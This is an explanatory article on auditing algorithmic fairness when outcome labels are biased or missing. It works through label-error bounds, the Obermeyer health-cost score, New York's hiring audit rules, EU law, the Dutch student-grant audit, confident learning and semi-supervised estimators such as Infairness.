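An auditor can use bounds to find how wrong the records would have to be before a conclusion changes. In the two-group example, the recorded false positive rate is 18.3 percent in group B and 10 percent in group A. Group B's true rate must still be higher than group A's unless group B has at least 76 hidden cases, at which point the rates could be equal or reversed. Since officials recorded 180 cases, they would have to have missed about 30 percent of the total. Judging whether they could plausibly miss that many is easier than estimating exactly how many they miss.

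Auditors can't determine α from the records. Fogliato and colleagues used the COMPAS data to try two published methods of estimating the share of reoffenders who were not arrested again. Both methods assume that the chance of arrest is constant within each race. The first gave 12 to 18 percent for white defendants and 7 to 12 percent for Black defendants, depending on the type of model. The second, which also assumes that the available features fully determine who reoffends, gave about 55 and 43 percent. These estimates are too far apart to be of much use for choosing α. Studies that ask people about their own offending may be a better guide, although people may not answer truthfully.

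The bounds also don't show where the true value lies between them. It can reach either extreme only if every hidden case falls on the same side of the model's cut-off. Fogliato and colleagues consider this unlikely, and in their simulations the hidden cases fell on both sides. An auditor therefore shouldn't report the worst case as an estimate. A wide range means only that the records are compatible with very different conclusions.

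The calculation also assumes that the label errors are all in one direction. Accounting for wrongful arrests would mean moving them from the recorded cases to the non-cases, which adds more unknown numbers. An auditor of a welfare model would probably need to allow for errors in both directions. In a small audit, sampling error widens the range further.

### Which fairness measures are most sensitive?

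Fogliato and colleagues had to derive a formula for each fairness measure, but Fawkes and colleagues automated the process. An auditor draws a diagram of how the recorded label relates to the true outcome, the person's group and the model's prediction, then sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. A program searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data under these assumptions. The auditor can change an assumption without deriving a new formula. The program reproduced the earlier COMPAS bounds.

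Fawkes and colleagues also reviewed datasets commonly used in fairness research, leaving out those that didn't involve a real decision. Every dataset had at least one of three problems. About 70 percent used a proxy for the outcome of interest, and 85 percent left out part of the relevant population. In 85 percent, the institution's other decisions can affect the outcome. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, more of its members may default, which will make the group look riskier in the bank's records.

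The researchers trained several kinds of model on these datasets and calculated how large each fairness gap could be as the labels became less reliable. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to unreliable labels. Gaps in false positive and false negative rates were more sensitive, and equalized odds was more sensitive still because it takes the larger of those two gaps. Measures based on predictive value were the most sensitive.

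In group B, if the records miss ten more cases than the auditor thinks, the selection rate is still 27 percent. The auditor's false positive rate could be off by about 1 point, and the true positive rate and positive predictive value by 3 to 4 points each. Positive predictive value is especially sensitive to wrong labels when a model flags few people, because each wrong label is then a larger share of those flagged.

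Wrong labels and missing people can together make an audit inconclusive, even when there are few of either. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, the income dataset, the researchers allowed for up to 5 percent wrong labels and up to 5 percent of the population missing. In the worst case, the true gap could then be as large as the measure allows. The audit therefore couldn't rule out extreme unfairness without further assumptions, though this doesn't show that the model was unfair.

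Adding assumptions narrows the range, sometimes too much. In the two-group example, an auditor who wrongly assumed that recording was unrelated to flags would accept a true positive rate of 88.9 percent with no sign that it was uncertain. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time to see which one produces the result.

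### When a better label exists

Sometimes the records already contain a better measure of the true outcome than the training label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. At the hospital they examined, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. It was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict medical costs.

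The score looked fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5 percent, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients cost $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

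The two results are compatible because the hospital's patients didn't all receive the same care for the same illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, the researchers point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust of doctors. A score that predicts costs accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as lower risk than an equally sick white patient, even if race isn't one of its inputs, as it wasn't here.

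Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, and the score selected fewer of them than their health warranted. Comparing selection rates wouldn't have revealed this. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those automatically identified for the programme, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. An auditor might have concluded from these rates that the score favoured Black patients.

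The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Patients need some contact with a clinic to have these tests, but the results depend less on a doctor's judgment than a diagnosis does.

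To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
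| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new highest-risk group accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, which fits the programme's purpose better.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers obtained this figure by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. They used each patient's actual health in the year concerned, which a model would have to predict in advance, so the 26.7 percent in the table is a more realistic guide to what a new label can achieve.

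The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training method but changed the label from future costs to an index that combined predictions of health and costs. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. Some improvement on this measure was expected because the new label included health, but the reduction shows how much of the bias came from the choice of label.

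Clustering the patients without the cost label would probably have worked less well. Black patients had more chronic conditions on average than white patients (1.9 against 1.2) but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 against 4.9 a year). Clusters based on visits and bills could therefore reproduce the same unequal access to care, and analysts would still need a measure of health to name them.

The hospital could replace its label because its files already contained diagnoses and test results. Police and welfare agencies have no comparable record of undetected offences and false claims.

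## How can fairness be audited without trusted outcomes?

An auditor can compare selection rates across groups without outcome labels. For example, a benefits office can compare how often its model flagged people in each group, even if it doesn't know who made false claims.

Biased records cannot distort a comparison of selection rates, but they can distort a model trained on them, and the comparison may then reveal that distortion. The earlier model, which exactly reproduced the officials' records, passed an equalized-odds check, but an auditor who compared selection rates would have found that it flagged 300 of 1,000 people in group A and only 180 of 1,000 in group B.

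But that auditor would not have known that the two groups had the same number of real cases. If only 180 people in group B had been real cases, a perfect model would also have flagged 180. The selection rates are the same in both situations, so an auditor cannot use them to tell unequal treatment from a real difference in outcomes.

Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model flags exactly the 30 real cases in one group of 100 people, and flags 30 people who are not real cases in another group of 100. Its selection rate is 30 percent in both groups.

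A gap in selection rates between groups is a reason to ask for an explanation. It is stronger evidence of unfairness when a source other than the disputed records suggests that the groups' true rates of the behavior being predicted are similar, as surveys of drug use do for Black and white Americans.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City bases its audits of hiring software on selection rates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an independent evaluation that tests a tool for disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral affects groups unequally. Employers need a new audit every year and must publish a summary of it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

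impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The calculation does not depend on how well the people selected later did the job.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant can prompt an investigation. A low ratio has no such consequence under Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

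Ratios for small groups are unstable. In DCWP's worked example of a résumé screener with 2,571 applicants, Native American women are the only combination of race and sex with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate.

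When a tool produces a score instead of a decision, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can understate the gap at the top of the ranking. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent of all applicants, it will interview about 6 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.66.

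When a flag is a burden, the ratio between groups can also look very different depending on whether the auditor compares the shares of flagged or unflagged people. If a fraud model flags 10 percent of one group and 5 percent of another, people in the first group are twice as likely to face an investigation. But 90 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second avoid one, and the ratio of those figures is about 0.95. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to this favourable outcome would find nothing wrong.

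Pooling data from different jobs can also hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million job applications that models from one company, pymetrics, judged by how applicants played online games. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 individual positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 percent had a ratio below 0.8 that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Those 10.6 percent of positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

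New York's rules allow the pooling that hid this. Several employers can share one audit of a tool, and DCWP doesn't require them to have used it for the same type of job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, as is already done under US employment standards.

The calculation also needs group labels. About 60 percent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer the missing labels, so they can only leave those people out and state how many there were. This avoids the errors of guessing race, but the audit may cover only a minority of applicants.

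By late 2026 the law was still in force, but its effect had been limited. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, and Bommasani and colleagues note that employers can decide whether the law applies to them. Enforcement may become stricter, as the law firm WilmerHale told clients that November, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), to expect more aggressive investigations by DCWP and to inventory their automated hiring tools. Federal policy was moving the other way, since a 2025 executive order had put the legal theory of disparate impact under scrutiny.

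### European law

EU law also defines indirect discrimination by its effects. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe indirect discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. They cite a case in which the EU's highest court ruled against a pension scheme that treated part-time workers differently. More than 80 percent of part-time workers in Spain were women, so the scheme indirectly discriminated by sex.

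An organisation can defend such a practice by showing that its aim is legitimate and its means are appropriate and necessary. Preventing the misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, but outcomes matter again when an agency has to justify its means. If its rule flags one group more often, the agency would presumably need evidence that the rule finds misuse. If its only evidence is a record of past investigations, the defence is no more reliable than the labels those investigations produced.

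Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training and test data of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also look for and correct biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. The duty to avoid errors seems to cover wrong labels, but a provider can't tell how many labels are wrong without something more reliable to compare them with.

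These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, also makes some group labels easier to obtain. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not age or sex. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

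The permission in Article 4a applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias has been corrected, and record why it was needed. The ban on sharing may make it hard for an outside auditor to work with individual records. Article 4a does not require organisations newly covered by the permission to look for bias. It also covers only group labels, so an agency that uses it to learn applicants' ethnicity still won't know which of them made false claims.

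### Clustering when group labels are missing

An auditor without group labels can look for groups in the remaining data. Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya devised in 2021 for recommendation systems, searches for groups of similar people whom a model treats differently from everyone else. In the version that Holstege and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Give each person a number that measures how the model treated them, such as 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Put everyone in one cluster.
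2. Pick the cluster in which this number varies most, leaving out any cluster picked before.
3. Split that cluster in two, so that people with similar features stay together.
4. Keep the split if both parts reach a minimum size and at least one part has an average no lower than the whole cluster's.
5. Return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

The flags influence which cluster the program picks, but only the features determine how it divides that cluster. Because a flag is a yes-or-no value, its variation (standard deviation) is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people in the cluster with a flag. This is largest when p is one half, so the program concentrates on clusters where about half the people have a flag.

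The second condition in step 4 never rejects a split. A cluster's average lies between the averages of its two parts, so one part always has an average at least as high. Whether a split is kept therefore depends on the minimum size.

For categorical features, step 3 uses k-modes. The centre of a cluster consists of the most common value of each feature, and each person joins the cluster whose centre has the fewest mismatches with their own values. A vocational student aged 17 who lives 1.5 kilometres from home has one mismatch with a centre of "vocational, 19–20, 1–2 km" and three with "university, 19–20, over 50 km".

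Clusters can differ by chance, and a program that searches for differences will tend to find these chance ones. Holstege and colleagues showed this with 1,000 simulated people from five groups that all had the same expected treatment. The clusters differed substantially in the data used to build them, but the differences disappeared in new data. Their version therefore builds the clusters on 80 percent of the data and sets aside the other 20 percent. It assigns each set-aside person to the nearest cluster centre, then tests whether each cluster's average differs from that of everyone outside it.

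Each additional cluster raises the chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 14 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with three clusters, each is tested at the 1.7 percent level. In the simulations, this kept the overall false alarm rate to 5 percent or less but made real differences harder to detect.

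Neither safeguard establishes that a difference is unfair. In another simulation, every person had a 50 percent chance of being a real case, whatever their features. A model trained on the results still gave different predictions to different clusters, and the standard test often found the differences statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest shuffling the outcomes many times to see how large a difference arises when features and outcomes are unrelated, but an auditor without outcomes cannot do this.

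### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a scoring rule to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The rule scored more than 350,000 students using their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, and staff used the resulting risk categories when deciding whom to investigate. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

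Holstege and colleagues applied the clustering method to this rule after the discrimination was known. Of the 298,882 students in the two years they studied, they had outcomes for only 3,179, whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand. They therefore compared selection rates, the share of students the rule classified as high risk.

The main analysis covers the 214,599 students in the 2014 data for whom DUO knew the distance to the parents. The clustering did not use students' backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands had supplied only totals for background, so the researchers estimated each cluster's share of students with a non-European background from the share in each combination of education, age and distance.

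| | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, often far from their parents |
| Cluster 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| Cluster 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students, often close to their parents |

The differences also appeared among the 42,920 students set aside for testing. The rule classified 49.5 percent of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14.0 percent of everyone else. Cluster 2's rate was only 2 percentage points below that of the other students, but in a sample this large the gap was statistically significant.

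The 2019 data, which contained far fewer students from universities and higher professional education, produced two clusters. In one, the rule classified 46 percent of students as high risk, and an estimated 36 percent had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17 and 14 percent. In both years, the cluster with the largest share of students classified as high risk also had the largest estimated share from the group that the earlier audit had found to be disadvantaged.

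### What the clusters add

The researchers built the clusters from the same three characteristics that the rule uses. It is therefore unsurprising that the clusters have different high-risk rates, because the purpose of a risk rule is to score some kinds of people higher than others. The rule itself is also short enough to read:

score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

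The education factor ranges from 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels to 0.8 for university. The points range from 120 for the youngest students who share a postcode with their parents to 5 for the oldest students living more than 50 kilometres away. The adjustment adds at most 30 points, depending on how a student's current age compares with the ages in official records. A score of 60 or more means high risk.

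Four types of education, five age groups and eight distances make 160 combinations. Before the adjustment, 80 of them are high risk, and in 79 of those 80 the student lives within 10 kilometres of the parents. A 19-year-old who lives 1.5 kilometres away scores 102 in the lowest vocational levels and 68 at university, and both scores count as high risk. At 30 kilometres the scores are 30 and 20, which do not count as high risk.

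Distance therefore matters much more than education in the rule. The clusters give a different impression because they divide students largely by education. The 50 percent rate in cluster 3 combines groups in which everyone is high risk with groups in which hardly anyone is. In this case, reading the rule is easier and more accurate than clustering the people it scored.

The clusters also don't show how often the rule flagged students with a non-European background. If background and risk category were unrelated within each cluster, about 28 percent of these students and 18 percent of the others would be high risk. But the high-risk half of cluster 3, for example, could include all of the cluster's students with a non-European background or none of them. Across the three clusters, the figures in the table are compatible with any high-risk rate for this group from 0 to about 90 percent.

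The figures from Statistics Netherlands are much more informative. They give the share of students with a non-European background in each of the 160 combinations. Because the rule gives nearly the same score to everyone in a combination, an auditor could use simple arithmetic to closely estimate the high-risk rate for each background, without clustering. The original audit had already used such data. Without such data, the clustering would have shown only that the rule often flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, and someone would have had to recognise that many of them had a migration background.

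Clustering could be more useful when a model has hundreds of inputs, too many to read as a table. An auditor could then use it to find combinations of features that deserve a closer look. Holstege and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for experts and say it cannot establish unlawful discrimination on its own.

The method can entirely miss a disadvantage that doesn't follow the clustered features. Suppose that in every cluster, 20 percent of students have a foreign-sounding name, and investigators visit 40 percent of those students and 15 percent of the others. The visit rate is then 20 percent in every cluster, so the tool finds no difference, although students with such names are more than twice as likely to get a visit. Including names among the features might reveal the problem, but the auditor would first have to suspect that names mattered.

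The method can also miss small groups. For the 2014 data, the researchers considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students, so a minority of 2,000 could not have formed its own cluster. The method can also make the opposite error, because a large gap between clusters may have nothing to do with any protected group. The audit doesn't show how often either error occurs on real data, because the researchers examined only one rule, which they already knew was discriminatory.

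### Wrong outcome labels

The clustering tool makes up for missing group labels, but it doesn't correct wrong outcome labels. Selection rates don't depend on outcome labels, but some of the other measures the tool accepts do. The OECD's *Unsupervised bias scan tool*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, lists false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy. All three compare the model's decisions with outcome labels, so a cluster's error rate is reliable only if those labels are.

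Suppose the tool found two clusters that matched groups A and B in the earlier example, where officials had missed many of the real cases in group B. It would report the same false gap in false positive rates as any other audit based on those records. Testing on held-out data would not expose the mistake, because officials would have missed cases there too. The Bonferroni correction guards against chance differences, but this gap comes from the missed cases and would become more statistically significant as records were added.

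DUO's 3,179 reviewed cases would also have been a weak basis for auditing error rates because staff had used the risk categories when choosing whom to investigate, so the reviewed students were probably not typical of the rest. To learn whether the rule wrongly flagged students with a non-European background more often than others, DUO would have needed reliable outcomes for a random sample that included students classified as low risk.

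## How far can a few trusted labels carry an audit?

DUO would have needed reliable outcomes for a random sample, which requires carefully investigating each person in it. Before starting those investigations, an auditor can search the existing labels for signs of bias. Afterwards, the auditor can use the unlabelled cases to learn more from a small sample.

### Searching for wrong labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate which labels are wrong by comparing each one with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on it. Their method works as follows:

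1. Split the data into parts, such as four. Train a model on all parts but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign an example to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the example out.
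4. Treat a label as suspect if it differs from the assigned class. Then scale up the counts to cover the examples left out, which gives an estimated error rate for each label.

The model has to predict labels for examples it wasn't trained on, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict that same label. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that predictions on the training examples would be overconfident.

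Suppose applications labeled fraud have an average predicted fraud probability of 0.40, and those labeled clean have an average predicted clean probability of 0.92. These averages are the thresholds for each class. An application labeled clean with a fraud probability of 0.45 meets the fraud threshold but not the clean one, so its label is suspect, even though 0.45 is below one half. If the method assigns 600 of 1,000 applications labeled clean to the clean class and 50 to fraud, it estimates that 7.7 percent of the clean labels are wrong (50 out of 650).

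These thresholds let the method find errors even where the wrong label is more common than the right one. Northcutt and colleagues prove that it finds every wrong label if the predictions are accurate enough and each label is more common in its own class than in any other. Officials who miss 60 percent of frauds but never accuse anyone wrongly would meet the second condition. But the proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which is false when labels are biased between groups.

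In the earlier audit example, officials recorded all 300 real cases in group A but only 180 of the 300 in group B. Suppose the features clearly identify the real cases, and the model predicts the recorded rates exactly. The table shows what happens to the 120 missed cases.

| Model and thresholds | Predicted probability of a "case" label for a missed case | Threshold for "case" | Missed cases found |
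|---|---|---|---|
| Model can't tell the groups apart | 0.80 | 0.80 | 120 |
| Model can tell them apart, one threshold for both | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Model can tell them apart, one threshold per group | 0.60 | 0.60 | 120 |

An auditor who used one threshold for both groups would conclude that group B's labels were fine. Separate thresholds solve this problem, but only because the features identify the real cases. They did not in the earlier two-group example, where 100 people in group B had the same description and therefore the same predicted probability, 0.42. The method would flag either all 58 of their "not a case" labels or none of them, although 18 were wrong.

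### A test on damaged image labels

Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to the face photographs described earlier, in which they had shrunk the outlines of some of the women. They treated each pixel as an example with the label "inside" or "outside", and calculated for each image

estimated error rate = suspect pixels / pixels inside the recorded or the predicted outline

When no outlines were shrunk, the average rate for women was 3.1 percent. It rose to 9.3 percent when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk and to 15.0 percent when half were. The rate for men, whose outlines were never altered, stayed between 2.7 and 3.3 percent. Most suspect pixels in the women's photographs lay just outside the recorded outlines, so the audit, which used no correct outlines, also showed that the recorded ones were too small.

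The method mostly failed when every woman's outline was shrunk. The estimated error rate for men and women together was 2.1 percent when no outlines were shrunk, 7.6 percent when half of the women's were, and only 3.1 percent when all of the women's were. When the researchers repeated the last calculation with the correct outlines instead of the recorded ones, the rates were 18.4 percent for women and 2.2 percent for men.

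Confident learning, like DivideMix, misses consistent mistakes because the model learns them. If every woman's outline is too small, the model also draws outlines that are too small for the women held out of training, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. When half of the outlines were intact, the model learned enough about the true edge to disagree with many of the damaged ones.

Labeling errors in both groups can also hide a difference between them. In another test, Parikh and colleagues simulated four annotators, three of whom shrank outlines by different amounts. The simulation altered 85 percent of the women's outlines and 65 percent of the men's. The estimated error rates for the two groups were almost identical, even though the model's true accuracy differed by 8.9 points between them.

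A large difference between groups may have a cause other than biased labels. On photographs of skin lesions, the estimated rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers changed any labels. The annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder for a model to outline. An auditor can use the estimates to decide which labels to re-examine, but must establish some outcomes independently to learn which explanation is right.

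### How many trusted outcomes does an audit need?

Suppose a model finds 70 percent of real cases in one group and 60 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.60)² = 353

real cases in each group. The auditor doesn't know in advance who the real cases are, so the only way to get a fair sample of them is to investigate people at random. If one person in ten is a real case, that takes about 3,530 investigations per group, or 7,060 in total. A gap half as large would take about four times as many.

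When real cases are rare, comparing false positive rates takes far fewer investigations than comparing true positive rates, because almost everyone investigated is a non-case. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20 and 10 percent takes about 196 non-cases per group, or 218 random investigations. The 500 random investigations suggested earlier for the southern district would therefore be enough to estimate its fraud rate and perhaps its false positive rate. But they would find only about 60 to 120 real cases, too few to detect a ten-point gap in true positive rates.

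An audit needs even more labels when groups or gaps are small. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) consider an example where one group makes up a fifth of the population, a fifth of each group are real cases, and the groups' true positive rates are 95 and 90 percent. An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of estimating that five-point gap to within one point needs at least 96,000 labelled people. On four real datasets, they found that estimates based on 50 to 200 labels were often two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

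### Filling in the missing outcomes

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, reduce the number of investigations by using the people whose outcomes nobody has checked. The auditor already knows how the model scored these people and whether it flagged them. Their method, Infairness, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample and establish each person's true outcome.
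2. Within each group, fit a regression that predicts the true outcome from the model's score, its decision to flag or not, and any other useful information, such as age.
3. Use the regression to give everyone outside the sample a probability m of being a real case.
4. Calculate the fairness measure from these probabilities.

For equal opportunity, let D be 1 for a flagged person and 0 for anyone else. The estimate is

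true positive rate of a group = Σ D × m / Σ m

gap = true positive rate of group A − true positive rate of group B

where each sum covers the members of one group outside the trusted sample. Suppose a model flags 10,000 people in a group, with an average m of 0.60, and doesn't flag 90,000 others, whose average m is 0.044. The expected numbers of real cases are 6,000 and about 4,000, so the true positive rate is about 60 percent. Anchlia and Choi's audit used a similar formula, but their probabilities depended on the assumption that all groups had equal rates of positive fair labels. Here they come from outcomes that someone has checked.

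The regression will probably be wrong about many individuals. Gao and Gronsbell prove that the estimate still approaches the true gap as the trusted sample grows, provided the regression includes an intercept, the score and the decision D. With an intercept, the fitted probabilities in the trusted sample add up to its number of real cases, apart from a small adjustment that stabilises the fit. Including D makes them add up correctly among flagged people too. If 65 of 100 flagged people in the sample are real cases, their fitted probabilities will total about 65 however badly the regression ranks them. The true positive rate depends only on the total number of real cases and the number among flagged people. Other measures, such as those that check whether predicted probabilities are accurate, require the score.

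The method is more precise than using the trusted sample alone because the regression explains some of the variation in outcomes. With the sample alone, each person contributes a random error proportional to

Y* × (D − true positive rate)

With Infairness, the error is proportional to

(Y* − m) × (D − true positive rate)

The better the regression predicts Y*, the smaller the second error. Gao and Gronsbell prove that Infairness has lower variance in large samples if the regression has the right form and its inputs carry information about the outcome. They can't guarantee an improvement when the form is wrong, but they found one in most of their simulations.

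Unlabelled data can improve some estimates even when the model scores people at random, because it lets the auditor count exactly how many people the model flagged. The variance of the estimated true positive rate then falls by the share of real cases in the group, which is 10 percent if one person in ten is a real case. The estimate of positive predictive value doesn't improve.

### Two medical audits

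Gao and Gronsbell first audited a model that identifies depression from hospital records. They had expert labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Besides the model's output, their regression could use age, sex, marital status and type of insurance. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5 percent. Neither gap was statistically significant.

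The second audit covered a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, with radiologists' labels for 500 patients and no labels for another 64,740. The variance of the estimated gap between men and women fell by 60.9 percent for true positive rates. For false positive rates, the paper reports a 56.3 percent reduction, but its efficiency ratio of 1.97 implies about 49 percent. The Infairness estimates showed a possible difference in true positive rates and no sign of one in false positive rates.

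Nobody knows the true gaps in either hospital dataset, so these audits show only that the estimates became more precise. The evidence for accuracy comes from the simulations, where the intervals contained the true gap about as often as they should with 400 labels. With only 100 labels, and about 40 in the smallest group, they contained it less often than they should, and so did the intervals from the other methods.

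Halving the variance halves the number of labels needed for a given precision. In the example with true positive rates of 70 and 60 percent, the auditor would need about 177 real cases per group instead of 353, or 1,765 random investigations instead of 3,530. If an agency can run only a fixed number of investigations, halving the variance would shrink a margin of error of 10 points only to about 7.

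### Two other ways to use unlabelled cases

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a model's predictions and uses the trusted sample to correct them. For an average, such as the fraud rate, the basic version is

estimate = average prediction for unlabelled cases + average of (Y* − prediction) in the trusted sample

If a model predicts a fraud rate of 12 percent among 20,000 unchecked applications, and its predictions for the trusted sample are 3 points too low on average, the corrected estimate is 15 percent. Infairness builds this correction into its regression, where the intercept makes the average error in the trusted sample almost zero, leaving little to correct.

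Prediction-powered inference usually uses an existing model's predictions unchanged, while Infairness adjusts them using other information about each person. Gao and Gronsbell add that the theory behind prediction-powered inference generally assumes the trusted sample is a stable share of all the data, whereas their theory allows that share to become negligible. They don't compare the two methods in their experiments, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

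The Bayesian method of Ji and colleagues needs fewer labels but makes a stronger assumption. It corrects the audited model's score s with a curve of a fixed form,

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a × log s + b × log(1 − s)))

and fits a, b and c for each group to the labelled cases. The groups' curves are tied together, so a group with few labels can borrow information from the others. The method then averages the corrected scores over unlabelled people and reports a range of plausible gaps.

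With ten labelled people from the income dataset Adult, the method's estimate of one neural network's accuracy gap between men and women was off by 5.1 points on average. Estimates from the ten labels alone were off by 19.7 points on average. The method brought similar improvements across most of the datasets and models. But Ji and colleagues found that its ranges became too narrow as they added labels, probably because the true relationship didn't follow the assumed curve.

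In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, the score's accuracy depended on a second characteristic that the curve ignored. With 400 labels, a simplified version of the Bayesian method substantially underestimated the gap, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true gap only about 70 percent of the time. With 1,000 labels, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true gap less than 40 percent of the time. When the curve had the right form, however, this method was the most precise of all. It may therefore be the best choice for an auditor with a few dozen labels, but an auditor with several hundred has good reason to prefer Infairness.

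### What makes a sample trustworthy

All these methods assume the labels in the trusted sample are correct. Suppose an auditor drew a random sample from group B but used the officials' findings as the outcomes. If officials missed flagged and unflagged cases equally often, Infairness would converge on the recorded false positive rate of 18.3 percent instead of the true 10 percent, and the unlabelled cases would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

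The people in the sample must also be chosen at random. Labels from past investigations usually fail this test as well, because officials chose whom to investigate. Take the group in which a model flagged 10,000 people, 6,000 of them real cases, and missed 4,000 real cases among the other 90,000. Suppose officials investigated 500 of the flagged people and found 300 real cases, then investigated 100 unflagged people after tip-offs and found 30. Even if every finding is correct, estimates based on them would be badly wrong, because 30% of the investigated unflagged people were real cases, compared with about 4% of all unflagged people.

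| Method | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|
| Investigated people only | 91% |
| Infairness, trained on the investigated people | 17% |
| Truth | 60% |

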